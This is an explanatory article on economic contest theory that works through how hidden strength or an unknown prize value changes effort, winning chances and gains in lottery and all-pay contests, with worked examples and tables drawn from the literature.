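# Contests with hidden strength: how uncertainty about an opponent changes effort and outcomes

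## What is a contest, and what can a player hide in one?

A contest is a competition in which each side spends effort that it cannot recover to raise its chance of winning a prize. When two colleagues compete for a promotion, both work late, but only one gets the post, and the loser does not get the evenings back. Two states that raise armies over the same piece of land are also in a contest. Effort is anything a side gives up to try to win, such as hours, money or soldiers. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, distinguishes contests, in which people fight over who will own something, from trade, in which they exchange things they already own. Economists have applied the theory to lobbying, lawsuits, elections, patent races and war.

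In many of these contests, a player knows its own strength much better than its rival's. A litigant can only guess how much the other side is willing to pay its lawyers, and a general staff can only estimate how much an enemy's factories produce. To measure the effect of this uncertainty, we first need a baseline in which all players know each other's strength.

### From effort to chances

The contest success function is the rule that turns the sides' efforts into their chances of winning. Levine and Mattozzi, in *Success in contests*, consider it as important to the study of contests as the production function is to the theory of the firm. In a lottery contest, the basic form that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, a side's chance of winning is its share of total effective effort. If two parties spend 3 million and 1 million on equally effective advertising, their chances are 75% and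 25%. If neither spends anything, each has an even chance.

In an all-pay contest, the side with the most effort wins for certain, and no one gets their effort back. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that this contest and the one where each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort are two ends of one scale. The scale comes from raising each side's effort to some power before taking shares. If one side puts in three times as much effort as the other, it has a 75% chance of winning with a power of 1 and a 90% chance with a power of 2. As the power grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, which is the all-pay contest.

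The raffle rule has some justification beyond convenience. Corchón reports a proof by Skaperdas that only this family of functions, with effort raised to some power, meets a short list of requirements. One is that chances must not depend on the units of effort, so two armies that both double in size face the same odds as before. Corchón doubts only the requirement that the odds between two players stay the same when a third drops out, and he gives a three-team football league as a counterexample. His doubt does not apply to contests between two sides.

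### Strength

Suppose that winning is worth v to a side and that each unit of effective effort costs it c. If it makes x units of effort and wins with chance p, its expected gain is

p·v − c·x.

Dividing by c gives

p·(v/c) − x.

Dividing all of a side's possible gains by the same number doesn't change which effort is best. A side that values the prize at 4 and pays 1 per unit of effort therefore makes the same effort as a side that values the prize at 1 and pays a quarter per unit, though the second side pays a quarter as much in total. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, uses this equivalence to cover differences in value and in cost with one set of formulas. A side's strength is v/c, the value of the prize divided by the cost per unit of effort.

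### The lottery contest with known strengths

Suppose the prize is worth 1 to both sides. Each unit that one side, the visible side, spends produces one unit of effective effort. Each unit that the other side, the hidden side, spends produces e units, so the strength ratio e is the hidden side's strength divided by the visible side's. The sides are named for contests in which the visible side cannot observe e, but for now both sides know it.

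If the hidden side spends h and the visible side spends s, the hidden side wins with chance

e·h / (e·h + s).

Each side adds spending until one more unit buys exactly one unit's worth of extra chance. For the hidden side that condition is

e·s / (e·h + s)² = 1,

and for the visible side it is

e·h / (e·h + s)² = 1.

The two conditions differ only in that s stands in one where h stands in the other, so h and s must be equal. Both sides spend the same amount, however unequal they are. Putting h = s back into either condition gives

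spending by each side = e / (1+e)²,

hidden side's chance of winning = e / (1+e).

These efforts are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own effort. Each side's expected gain is its chance of winning minus its effort, which comes to e²/(1+e)² for the hidden side and 1/(1+e)² for the visible side.

| Strength ratio e | Spending by each side | Hidden side's chance | Hidden side's expected gain | Visible side's expected gain |
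|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Effort is highest when the two sides are equally strong. Together they then spend half the value of the prize, and they spend less as they become more unequal. Economists call this the discouragement effect. As a share of the prize, each side's spending equals its own chance of winning multiplied by its rival's chance, and that product is largest when both are one half. Extra effort improves a side's chances most when the contest is close. When one side is much stronger, the weaker side gains little from extra effort, and the stronger side faces a weak challenge and does not need to spend much either. Small differences in strength reduce effort only slightly. A side with one and a half times its rival's strength still spends 0.24 of the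 prize, compared with 0.25 at parity.

The visible side's best reply also rises and then falls as its rival's effort grows. If the hidden side makes y units of effective effort, the best reply is √y − y, which peaks when y is 0.25 and reaches zero when y is 1. Spending 0.16 is best against both a rival a quarter as strong and a rival four times as strong, because the visible side needs little effort to compete with the weaker rival and would gain little from more effort against the stronger one.

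When the two sides value the prize differently, effort peaks at parity only as a fraction of what the prize is worth to each side. Baik, in *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players*, finds that past parity, a further gain in one player's ability lowers both players' effort, while a player who comes to value the prize more always tries harder. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, likewise finds that when the stronger side's valuation rises, its own effort rises and the weaker side's falls. The formulas above reconcile these findings, since each side spends the same fraction of its own prize, e/(1+e)². For example, if the prize is worth 4 to one side and 1 to the other, and effort costs both the same, the first spends 0.64 and the second 0.16, which is 16% of the prize's value to each.

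Spending in an all-pay contest also peaks when the sides are equally strong, but the weaker side does worse. Neither side can settle on a fixed effort, because its rival could then win by adding a little more, so both must randomise. In the equilibrium set out by Baye and colleagues, at a strength ratio of 4, the weaker side stays out three times in four and gains nothing on average, while the stronger side gains three quarters of the prize. Each side spends an average of one eighth of the prize, compared with one half at equal strength.

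The side with the better chance of winning in equilibrium is the favourite, and the other is the underdog. These terms come from Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987). The favourite need not be the more able side, since an able player who cares little about the prize can be the underdog against a less able one who badly wants it. Dixit found that a favourite who can commit its effort in advance spends more than it would in an ordinary equilibrium, while an underdog who can do so spends less. For example, if the favourite is twice as strong as its rival and both move at once, each spends 0.22 and the favourite gains 0.44. If the favourite moves first and its rival can see its effort, the favourite spends 0.50, the rival's best reply is to spend nothing, and the favourite gains 0.50. If the underdog moves first instead, it spends only 0.125.

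### Types, priors and equilibrium

Everything so far assumes that both sides know e. If they don't, how hard a player fights depends on how strong it thinks its rival is. It also depends on how strong it thinks the rival believes it to be, since that belief affects the rival's effort, and then on what the rival thinks about that, and so on. This endless chain of beliefs held up game theory for years, until Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to cut it off.

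Harsanyi's device is an imaginary lottery held before the game starts. It assigns each player a type, which is one of the strengths that player may have. Each player sees its own type but not its rival's, and both know the odds of the lottery. A player's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to its rival's possible types before the contest. Because both players reason from the same odds, each can also work out what its rival must believe, so one table of probabilities replaces endless guessing about each other's guesses. His example was a price war between two firms that do not know each other's costs or financial resources.

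The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each type of each player, in which each plan is the best reply to the rival's plans given the priors. A player needs a plan even for types it does not have, because the rival cannot tell which type it faces and has to weigh what each would do. Suppose the hidden side is equally likely to be as strong as the visible side or nine times as strong. The equilibrium then consists of three effort levels, one each for the equal type, the strong type and the visible side. With full knowledge, the visible side would exert an effort of 0.25 against the equal type and 0.09 against the strong one. Without it, the visible side has to choose a single effort level for both, and both types of the hidden side know this when they choose their own efforts.

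The assumption that players share the same odds is a strong one, and Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Wärneryd also points out that Harsanyi's games cover only a manageable part of the situations in which somebody has the facts wrong. A player who has never conceived of a particular rival or kind of weapon has no prior over it, so the method cannot be applied.

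### What a player can hide

The most obvious things a player can hide are how much it values winning and how much its effort costs. In a lottery contest, only the ratio of the two matters to the opponent, because the opponent's best effort depends on the effective effort it will face, and value and cost affect that only through their ratio. So a spy who learns what an enemy's shells cost, but not how much the enemy wants the province, still does not know the enemy's strength.

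A player can also hide the size of its budget. In the lottery contest with known strengths, no player wants to spend more than a quarter of what winning is worth to it, so a player whose funds equal half the prize behaves exactly like one with ten times the prize. A hidden budget matters when it is small enough to stop a player from spending as much as it would like, or when the forces have no other use, as when two armies of fixed size spread themselves over many fronts. A large reserve can also count as strength in the lottery contest if it lowers the cost of each unit of effort.

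A player may also not know how many rivals it has. By Corchón's formula for equal players, each of two contenders spends 0.25 of the prize, each of three spends 0.22 and each of four about 0.19, while their total spending rises from one half to two thirds to three quarters of the prize. So a player who believes it has one equal rival when it has three will spend more than it should and win less often than it expects. In a contest between two equal players, however, a third whose effort costs at least twice as much as theirs does best to spend nothing, so its presence does not affect the contest.

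Finally, a player can hide moves it has already made. Game theorists distinguish this from hiding attributes. A game has incomplete information when players do not know each other's attributes, such as values and costs, and imperfect information when they have not seen each other's actions. Harsanyi's lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information by treating a rival's unknown strength as a move by nature that the player did not see.

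Concealing a move can hurt the player who made it. The favourite in the example above gained by spending 0.50 first because its rival saw this and gave up. Had the favourite spent the same sum in secret, the rival would have spent its usual 0.22, and the favourite would have gained only 0.32, less than the 0.44 of an ordinary contest. Wärneryd illustrates this with the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter attack but does not tell anyone. He also cites Bagwell's result that even slight doubt about whether a rival has correctly observed a commitment can destroy its effect.

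Either one player or both may be ignorant of the other's strength. With one-sided ignorance, the strength of one player (the hidden side) is secret, and the strength of the other (the visible side) is known to both. A listed company that publishes its accounts is roughly the visible side when it faces a privately owned competitor. With two-sided ignorance, each player knows its own strength and has only a prior over its rival's, as in Harsanyi's price war. The two-sided case is much harder to solve, because each player's best effort depends on how much effort its rival would make at every possible strength. In 2010 Wärneryd could point to only a handful of solved special cases of the lottery contest.

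## How does a player fight an opponent whose strength it cannot see?

After a car accident, a driver claims compensation from an insurer that does not know how serious his injuries are. Both sides spend money on evidence and lawyers, and each unit of money the claimant spends buys a more convincing case if his injuries are worse. Epstein and Mealem, in *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, give this as an example of a contest with one-sided private information. The insurer (the visible side) has to choose one budget to use against the claimant (the hidden side), whether his case is strong or weak.

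The rules are the same as in the lottery contest with known strengths, except that the visible side has only a prior over e. Both sides choose their spending at the same time.

### How each type replies

Write y for the visible side's spending and z for the hidden side's effective effort. Producing z costs a type with strength ratio e the amount z/e, so its expected gain is

z/(z + y) − z/e.

It adds effort until one more unit raises its chance of winning by exactly what that unit costs:

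y/(z + y)² = 1/e.

Solving for z gives the type's best reply,

z = √(e·y) − y.

If e is no larger than y, this is zero or negative, and the type spends nothing. For a type that does fight, the total effective effort z + y equals √(e·y), and the rest follows from that:

visible side's chance against type e = √(y/e),

type e's chance = 1 − √(y/e),

type e's expected gain = (1 − √(y/e))².

The gain shrinks as y grows, so a type benefits from secrecy exactly when secrecy makes the visible side spend less.

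A type's best reply, like the visible side's in the contest with known strengths, rises and then falls as its rival spends more. It peaks when the rival's spending, y, equals e/4. A type as strong as the visible side therefore spends more as y rises towards 0.25, while a type a quarter as strong starts spending less once y passes 0.0625. *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise* (Denter and Sisak, 2010) studies the same contest as a fight between two lobbying groups and traces its results to this difference, in which more effort by a rival makes the favourite try harder and the underdog try less.

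### What the visible side spends

The visible side cannot adjust y to the type it meets. Taking each type's effort as given, one more unit of spending raises its chance against type e by z/(z + y)². Putting in the type's reply turns this into

1/√(e·y) − 1/e.

The visible side weighs these returns by its prior and spends until the average return equals 1, the cost of the unit. With E[ ] for the average over types, the condition is

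E[1/√e]/√y − E[1/e] = 1,

and therefore

y = ( E[1/√e] / (1 + E[1/e]) )².

If there is only one possible strength, this reduces to e/(1+e)², the spending in the contest with known strengths.

Epstein and Mealem solve the case of two types, a weak one with ratio e_L and probability p_L and a strong one with ratio e_H and probability p_H. Their solution is the same formula multiplied out:

y = e_L·e_H · [ (p_L·√e_H + p_H·√e_L) / (e_L·e_H + p_L·e_H + p_H·e_L) ]².

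*Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014) extends the equilibrium to any number of types and to a continuous range, and proves there is no other equilibrium in which players choose definite amounts of effort. These formulas assume every type fights.

When both strengths are known, each side spends its own chance of winning multiplied by its rival's. If one side's strength is hidden, each of its possible types still spends this product, and the visible side spends the average of the product over all types. The hidden side's average spending therefore equals the visible side's spending, y, so total spending averages 2y.

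### A rival that is either equal or a quarter as strong

Suppose the hidden side is equally likely to be a quarter as strong as the visible side or just as strong. Then 1/√e is 2 for the weak type and 1 for the equal type, with an average of 1.5, and 1/e is 4 or 1, with an average of 2.5. The visible side spends

y = (1.5/3.5)² = (3/7)² = 9/49 ≈ 0.184.

The weak type replies with an effective effort of 0.031, which costs it 0.122. The equal type replies with 0.245.

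| | Visible side knows e | Visible side does not know e |
|---|---|---|
| Visible side's spending against the weak type | 0.16 | 0.184 |
| Visible side's spending against the equal type | 0.25 | 0.184 |
| Weak type's spending | 0.16 | 0.122 |
| Equal type's spending | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Weak type's chance of winning | 20% | 14.3% |
| Equal type's chance of winning | 50% | 57.1% |
| Weak type's expected gain | 0.04 | 0.020 |
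| Equal type's expected gain | 0.25 | 0.327 |
| Visible side's average chance of winning | 65% | 64.3% |
| Visible side's average gain | 0.445 | 0.459 |
| Average total spending | 0.41 | 0.367 |

At y, extra spending raises the visible side's chance of winning at a rate of 4/3 per unit against the equal type and 2/3 per unit against the weak type. The two types are equally likely, so the average rate is 1, which equals the cost of a unit, and the visible side has no reason to change y. The two hidden types are already playing their best replies by construction, so this is an equilibrium.

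Those two returns also explain why the insurer, whose strength is visible, chooses a compromise level of spending. Against a weak claimant, its last 1,000 of legal spending is partly wasted, since it would probably have won anyway. Against a strong claimant, it would have done better to hire more lawyers. Changing its spending to correct one mistake would make the other worse. If the insurer learned the claimant's type after he could no longer change his plans, it would spend 0.25 against the equal type and 0.144 against the weak one.

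The visible side spends 0.184, which is closer to the 0.16 it would spend against a known weak rival than to the 0.25 it would spend against a known equal, because the return on its effort falls faster against a weak rival than against a strong one. The square root of y is a weighted average of the square roots of the amounts it would spend against each known type, with each type weighted by its probability times (1 + 1/e). Here the two types are equally likely, so the weights on the weak and equal types are in the ratio 5 to 2, and the square root of y is (5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5)/7 = 3/7, as before.

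Not knowing its rival's strength slightly raises the visible side's average gain, from 0.445 to 0.459. All of the benefit comes from the weak type, which faces spending of 0.184 instead of 0.16, is discouraged and cuts its own spending by about a quarter. The visible side's gain against it rises from 0.64 to 0.673. Against the equal type the visible side spends too little, but it loses only 0.005 because the equal type also spends slightly less. Denter and Sisak compare this to the advantage that a favourite gains by moving first. Not knowing that its rival is weak commits the visible side to some extra spending without any announcement.

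They prove that, when the hidden side's possible strengths are equally likely and every type fights, the visible side prefers not to know its rival's strength whenever its own is above the geometric mean of those possible strengths. The geometric mean of a quarter and one is a half, so a visible side with strength 1 prefers ignorance. Ignorance only helps if the hidden side knows about it. A visible side that secretly learned its rival's type would do better still, with an average gain of 0.468, because the hidden types would keep fighting as if it were ignorant. Denter and Sisak find that the visible side never gains from ignorance in the all-pay contest.

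### When the weak type gives up

A hidden type gives up when its strength ratio e is no higher than the visible side's spending. This cannot happen when the visible side knows e, because it then spends e/(1+e)², which is always less than e. Against a rival it knows to be weak, it spends so little that the rival still finds it worthwhile to compete for a small chance of winning. Under uncertainty, the visible side also has to prepare for the strong type, so it may spend enough to make the weak type give up.

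Suppose there are two types and the weak one has given up. The visible side already beats it for certain, so extra effort earns a return only against the strong type. The condition for the best y becomes

p_H · ( 1/√(e_H·y) − 1/e_H ) = 1,

which gives

y = p_H²·e_H / (e_H + p_H)².

The weak type gives up if its strength, e_L, is no higher than this amount. If the strong type is as strong as the visible side and the two types are equally likely, the amount is 0.25/2.25, or 1/9, so the weak type fights only if it is more than a ninth as strong as the visible side.

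If the weak type is a sixteenth as strong, for example, the formula for when all types fight gives y = 0.069 and negative spending for the weak type, so it doesn't apply. Instead, the visible side spends 0.111, and the weak type stays out and gains nothing. If the visible side had known its rival was this weak, it would have spent 0.055, and the rival would have had a 5.9% chance of winning. The equal type benefits more than before, gaining 0.444 instead of 0.25.

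The visible side no longer benefits from ignorance in this example. Its average gain is 0.556, compared with 0.568 if it knew which type it faced. The visible side saves little by deterring the weak type, which would have put up little fight anyway, and loses more by underspending against the equal type. The example shows that Denter and Sisak's result on ignorance depends on the assumption that all types fight.

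According to Epstein and Mealem, the weak type drops out only if the strong type is fairly likely and is closer in strength to the visible side than the weak type is. How likely the strong type must be depends on how weak the weak type is. If the strong type is as strong as the visible side, a weak type with a tenth of that strength drops out once the probability of the strong type reaches about 46%. A weak type with more than a quarter of the visible side's strength never drops out, because the visible side never spends more than 0.25 in this contest, however likely it thinks the strong type is.

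With more than two types, the calculation goes in rounds. The first round calculates y as if all types fight. Each later round drops every type whose strength ratio is no higher than the latest y, then recalculates y with only the remaining types in the two averages. Each round raises y, so no type that has dropped out comes back. *Information Disclosure in Contests* does much the same by treating types that give up as types that place no value on the prize. *Activity and inactivity in a rent-seeking contest with private information* (Schoonbeek and Winkel, 2006) finds the exact conditions for giving up when one player, whose value for the prize is secret and either high or low, faces several rivals who all value the prize equally.

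### When uncertainty raises effort and when it lowers it

In the quarter-or-equal example, uncertainty makes the visible side spend more than it would against a known weak rival and less than it would against a known equal. Epstein and Mealem's first result shows that, in general, when the rival can be one of two types, the visible side's spending always lies between the two amounts it would spend if it knew its rival's type. The product e_L·e_H determines which of those amounts is larger.

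The visible side spends the same against a known rival with strength ratio e as against one with ratio 1/e, so the effect of uncertainty depends on the product of the hidden side's two possible ratios. If the hidden side is either a quarter or four times as strong, the product is 1 and the visible side spends 0.16 against either type when it can recognise them. It also spends 0.16 when it cannot, whatever the odds of each type, so hiding the type changes nothing for either side. If the product is below 1, the strong type is closer to parity, and the visible side spends more against it than against the weak type when it can tell them apart. Uncertainty therefore raises the visible side's spending against the weak type and lowers it against the strong type. If the product is above 1, the weak type is closer to parity and these effects are reversed.

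Now suppose that the hidden side is either equal to the visible side or nine times as strong, which makes the product 9. If the two cases are equally likely, the average of 1/√e is 2/3 and the average of 1/e is 5/9, so the visible side again spends 9/49, or 0.184. This is less than the 0.25 it would spend against a known equal, but about twice the 0.09 it would spend against a rival known to be nine times as strong. When the hidden side is nine times as strong, the visible side spends 0.184 for a one-in-seven chance of winning, which leaves it 0.041 worse off on average than if it had not entered.

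| Averages over both types | Quarter or equal, e known | Quarter or equal, e hidden | Equal or nine times, e known | Equal or nine times, e hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible side's spending | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.17 | 0.184 |
| Visible side's chance | 65% | 64.3% | 30% | 28.6% |
| Visible side's gain | 0.445 | 0.459 | 0.13 | 0.102 |
| Total spending | 0.41 | 0.367 | 0.34 | 0.367 |

Under uncertainty, a visible side that is probably stronger fights less and is slightly better off, while one that is probably weaker fights more and loses about a fifth of its already small gain. In both cases the visible side's chance of winning falls by less than two percentage points, so secrecy mostly changes how much effort the two sides spend and which hidden type benefits.

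Epstein and Mealem's second result concerns rent dissipation, their term for the two sides' total spending. If the hidden side is the weak type, average total spending is higher under uncertainty than with known strengths if and only if e_L·e_H is below 1. If the hidden side is the strong type, it is higher if and only if the product is above 1. This follows from the first result because total spending is twice the visible side's spending, whether or not strengths are known.

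This result is easy to misread because it compares spending averaged over both types with spending in a known contest against one of them. In the quarter-or-equal example, the average under uncertainty is 0.367, which is more than the 0.32 that the two sides would spend if both knew the hidden side was weak. But when the hidden side really is weak, the two sides together spend 0.184 + 0.122 = 0.306, so uncertainty lowers total spending in that case.

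Finding out whether uncertainty raises total effort requires comparing the average effort of both sides, as the table does. Denter and Sisak prove a rule for cases where the visible side's strength lies between those of the opponent's two possible types. Uncertainty lowers total effort if the visible side is stronger than the geometric mean of the two types, and raises it if the visible side is weaker. *Information Disclosure in Contests* shows that the rule holds for two types however likely each type is, but that the result is more complicated with three or more.

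Both papers let types differ in how much they value the prize and assume that every unit of effort costs the same, so effort and spending are the same. If types differ in ability instead, uncertainty can in extreme cases move effort and spending in opposite directions. Suppose the hidden player has a 10% chance of being as strong as the visible player and a 90% chance of being 100 times as strong. Uncertainty then raises average total effective effort from 0.94 to 1.56 but lowers average total spending from 0.068 to 0.059.

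Uncertainty also affects how often the stronger side wins. In the quarter-or-equal example, the visible side overspends on a weak rival and wins 85.7% of the time instead of 80%, so the prize goes to the stronger contender more often. In the equal-or-nine example, the visible side overspends on a much stronger rival and wins 14.3% of the time instead of 10%, so the prize goes to the weaker contender more often. The economists Hurley and Shogren warn of the same effect in *Asymmetric information contests* (1998). Because players who care relatively little about the prize can become more likely to win, predictions of efficiency that ignore private information will be wrong, and not always in the same direction.

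### Why effort falls with risk

Sorokin and Matros, in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), credit Hurley and Shogren with beginning the work on contests with incomplete information. In *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information* (1998), Hurley and Shogren consider a player who does not know how much its opponent values the prize. One of their examples is a dispute over preserving a landscape, where no market price shows how much the other side cares. Ewerhart and Quartieri, in *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information*, classify the model as one with a continuous range of types. Hurley and Shogren find that the effect of the uninformed player's effort is uncertain, and that the player exerts less effort as this risk grows, so its average chance of winning falls.

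The equilibrium above shows how this can happen. The visible side spends the average, over types, of its chance of winning multiplied by its chance of losing. Write P for its chance against a given type. The average of P(1 − P) equals the average chance multiplied by one minus the average chance, less the variance of P:

y = E[P]·(1 − E[P]) − Var(P).

The more the visible side's chances differ from one type to another, the less it spends for a given average chance.

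In the quarter-or-equal example, the player's chance of winning is 85.7% against the weak type and 42.9% against the equal type, an average of 64.3%. Against a known rival that it would beat 64.3% of the time, its effort would be 0.230. When it cannot see the rival's type, its effort is 0.184, which is 0.230 minus the variance of its chances, 0.046. Effort falls because uncertainty replaces one moderately close contest with a mixture that includes a more lopsided one, where extra effort raises the chance of winning by less.

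The chance of winning, P = √(y/e), depends on y. If the possible values of 1/√e spread out while their average stays the same, y falls. The average chance of winning also falls, because it equals √y times the average of 1/√e. Both results match what Hurley and Shogren report.

More spread in 1/√e, which measures how beatable the hidden side is, always lowers effort, but more spread in e itself can raise it. In the equal-or-nine example, the average strength ratio is 5. The visible side would spend 0.139 against a rival it knew to be five times as strong, but it spends 0.184 against one that has an equal chance of being just as strong or nine times as strong. The chance of meeting an equal gives it more reason to fight.

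### How much depends on the lottery rule

In a lottery contest, when the visible side is ahead, each unit it adds makes the weaker side's effort less effective. This effect drives several of these results and is why a weak type facing a larger budget cuts back or gives up. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this effect suppression and show that it holds in every contest where each side's chance of winning is its share of total effort after efforts are raised to a power. The all-pay contest is the extreme case.

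They argue that some real contests work the other way, which they call empowerment. In a patent race with strong patent protection, the leading firm's further research gives it more control over the promising line of work and makes its rival's research less productive. Where ideas leak easily through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, the leader's research can help the firm behind. A lead in an election campaign can attract donors and brokers, or draw scrutiny that makes the trailing candidate's spending more effective.

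Their model uses a cubic contest success function with one parameter that can be set to produce either suppression or empowerment. Both players have private costs drawn from the same distribution, and uncertainty lowers their effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. The formula has to be cut off where it would give probabilities below 0 or above 1, and when efforts are very unequal, a player's extra effort can even reduce its chance of winning. Because the players are in symmetric positions, the model does not directly overturn the one-sided results, in which total spending under the lottery rule can rise or fall depending on which side is probably stronger. But a visible side that is ahead can count on extra spending to discourage a weak hidden rival only where its lead makes that rival's effort less effective.

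## What changes when both sides are guessing, or when the prize is what is unknown?

When two companies sue each other, each may have to guess how strong the other's case is and choose its effort against a rival that is also unsure. The insurer in the car accident example was in a simpler position, because its own strength was public and only the driver's was secret. In other contests, the sides know each other well enough, and the uncertainty is about what the prize is worth. For example, two companies may compete for a mining licence when only one of them has drilled on the site.

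### When each side knows only its own strength

Suppose the prize is worth either 1 or 4 to each of two players, with even odds, and one player's value tells you nothing about the other's. Effort costs both players 1 per unit, so a player's value is also its strength. Each player knows its own value but not its rival's. Malueg and Yates solved a lottery contest of this kind in 2004, and Wärneryd sets out a version in which both types spend the same fraction of what the prize is worth to them. If the low value is v_L and the high value is v_H, the fraction is

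(v_L² + 6·v_L·v_H + v_H²) / (8·(v_L + v_H)²).

For values of 1 and 4 this is 0.205, so a weak player spends 0.205 and a strong one spends 0.82.

As in contests where only one side is guessing, each type spends a share of its prize equal to its chance of winning times its chance of losing, averaged over the opponents it might face. Against an equal, that product is 0.25. If both types spend the same share, the strong type makes four times as much effort as the weak one and wins 80% of their contests, so the product is 0.16. Each type meets an equal half the time, so the average is 0.205 for both, which is consistent with their spending the same share.

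| Match | How often | Total effort, strengths known | Total effort, strengths private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 against 4 | 25% | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 1 against 4 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.025 |
| Average | | 1.025 | 1.025 |

Expected total effort is 1.025 whether strengths are private or known. Keeping strengths private only moves effort from even matches to uneven ones. Each type of contestant also wins as often and gains as much on average as it would if strengths were known.

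This equality depends on the even odds. If four players in five are strong, a strong player mostly meets equals and makes effort worth 22% of its prize, while a weak player mostly meets stronger rivals and makes effort worth only 15%. The strong type then makes about six times the weak type's effort instead of four times, so uneven matches become more lopsided and give both players less reason to compete. Private information lowers expected total effort from 1.56 to 1.49. If only one player in five is strong, the strong type makes about 3.3 times the weak type's effort, and private information raises expected total effort from 0.66 to 0.69.

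Wasser (2010), in *Rent-seeking Contests under Symmetric and Asymmetric Information*, finds the same reversal for players who differ in cost. Private information lowers effort if low costs are more likely than high ones, and raises it if they are less likely. He also computes equilibria for costs that can take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, and again finds that neither private nor complete information always produces more effort. The differences are tiny. When all costs in the range are equally likely, private information adds about 0.0006 to each player's average effort, which is at least 0.25. The largest gap he reports for two players in the basic lottery contest is about 0.0015.

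One result holds for any distribution of costs, as long as both players' costs come from the same one. A player who cannot see its rival's cost never makes more effort than it would against a rival known to have the same cost as its own. Fey noticed this in a numerical example in 2008, and Wasser proved it. It follows from the averaging rule, because the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing is never more than a quarter.

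### Is there always one equilibrium?

Formulas like the one above are rare. Gallice (2017), in *An approximate solution to rent seeking contests with private information*, notes that the general problem, with any number of players and values spread over a continuous range, quickly becomes intractable. Without a formula, it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists, or that there is only one. Fey (2008) proved that one exists for two players whose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in a far wider set of cases, as long as each player has a finite number of types. Players' strengths can be private, and even correlated, and the value of the prize can be unknown.

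The existence proof requires constant or diminishing returns to effort. For lottery contests, it also excludes situations where exactly one player has money to spend, because an equilibrium may not exist in those cases. A player who knows that its only rival has no money wants to spend the smallest possible amount above zero, and there is no such amount. A weaker condition is enough when all players are in the same position.

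### When only one side knows what the prize is worth

Suppose the mining site is worth the same to both companies, either 1 or 4 with even odds. One company has drilled and knows the value, while the other knows only the odds. The two are equally strong whatever the site is worth, so the strength ratio is 1, but the uninformed company does not know its own strength because that depends on the site's value.

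Wärneryd's solution for the lottery contest has the uninformed company spend a quarter of

(the average of √value)².

The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the company spends 0.5625, as if the site were worth 2.25 rather than its average value of 2.5. The informed company responds with a different effort for each value.

| | Informed company | Uninformed company |
|---|---|---|
| Spending if the site is worth 1 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
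| Spending if the site is worth 4 | 0.938 | 0.563 |
| Average spending | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Chance of winning if the site is worth 1 | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of winning if the site is worth 4 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Average chance of winning | 43.75% | 56.25% |
| Average gain | 0.813 | 0.563 |

Total effort is 1.125. If both companies knew the value, or if neither did, it would be 1.25.

The uninformed company wins more often because its effort is steady. Both companies spend the same on average, but the informed one spends little on a poor site and a lot on a rich one. In a lottery contest, a cut in effort lowers the chance of winning more than an equal increase raises it.

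The uninformed company earns less because, when it wins, the odds are two to one that the site is the poor one. Wärneryd compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where winning suggests that the bidder has overestimated the object's value. A rational company expects this, so it treats the site as worth less than its average value.

In more extreme cases, the uninformed company can win nearly all the time and still gain much less than its rival. If the site has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth 121, the uninformed company spends 1. The informed company stays out when the site is worth 1 and spends 10 when it is worth 121. The uninformed company wins 91% of the time but gains 1 on average, while the informed company gains 10.

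Each company has a reason to drill to find out what the site is worth. When neither knows, each gains 0.625. If only one drills, its gain rises to 0.813 and its rival's falls to 0.563, so the rival has a reason to drill too. If both drill, each gains 0.625 again, minus the cost of drilling.

*Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) extends these results to partly informed players. In a two-player lottery contest over a common prize, both sides spend the same on average, whatever each knows. If one side knows everything the other knows and more, and both always fight, the better-informed side wins no more often than its rival but gains at least as much. The same results apply when the prize's value is known but both sides face the same unknown cost of effort, as two armies might if neither knew how bad the weather would be.

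With more than two players, a better-informed player still gains at least as much as a worse-informed one but doesn't always win less often. Aiche and colleagues give an example with eight players and a prize equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. The only player who knows the value wins 13.1% of the time, and each of the others wins 12.4% of the time. Average spending can also differ between players. In their example with two informed players and one uninformed player, each informed player spends more on average than the uninformed one.

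### Private information in all-pay contests

In an all-pay contest, the uninformed company no longer wins more often than the informed one. Wärneryd (2013) shows in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* that each side wins half the time. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013) prove the same in *Common-value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information* and work out the only equilibrium, in which both sides randomise.

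For the site worth 1 or 4, the informed company picks an effort at random between 0 and 0.5 if the site is poor, and between 0.5 and 2.5 if it is rich. The uninformed company picks from each range half the time. Averaged over both kinds of site, the two companies' efforts follow the same distribution, so each wins half the time and spends 0.875 on average. But the uninformed company wins 75% of the poor sites and only 25% of the rich ones, so it gains nothing on average, while the informed company gains 0.75. Total effort is 1.75, compared with 2.5 if both companies knew the value or neither did.

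When budgets are limited, the informed player can do worse than the uninformed one. In an example from Einy and colleagues, the prize is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3, and neither player can spend more than 5/6. The uninformed player always spends the maximum. The informed player does the same when the prize is worth 2 or 3, but stays out when it is worth 1, because an even chance of winning would be worth less than the 5/6 it would spend. The uninformed player therefore wins the smallest prize unopposed, and gains 0.333 on average, compared with 0.278 for the informed player.

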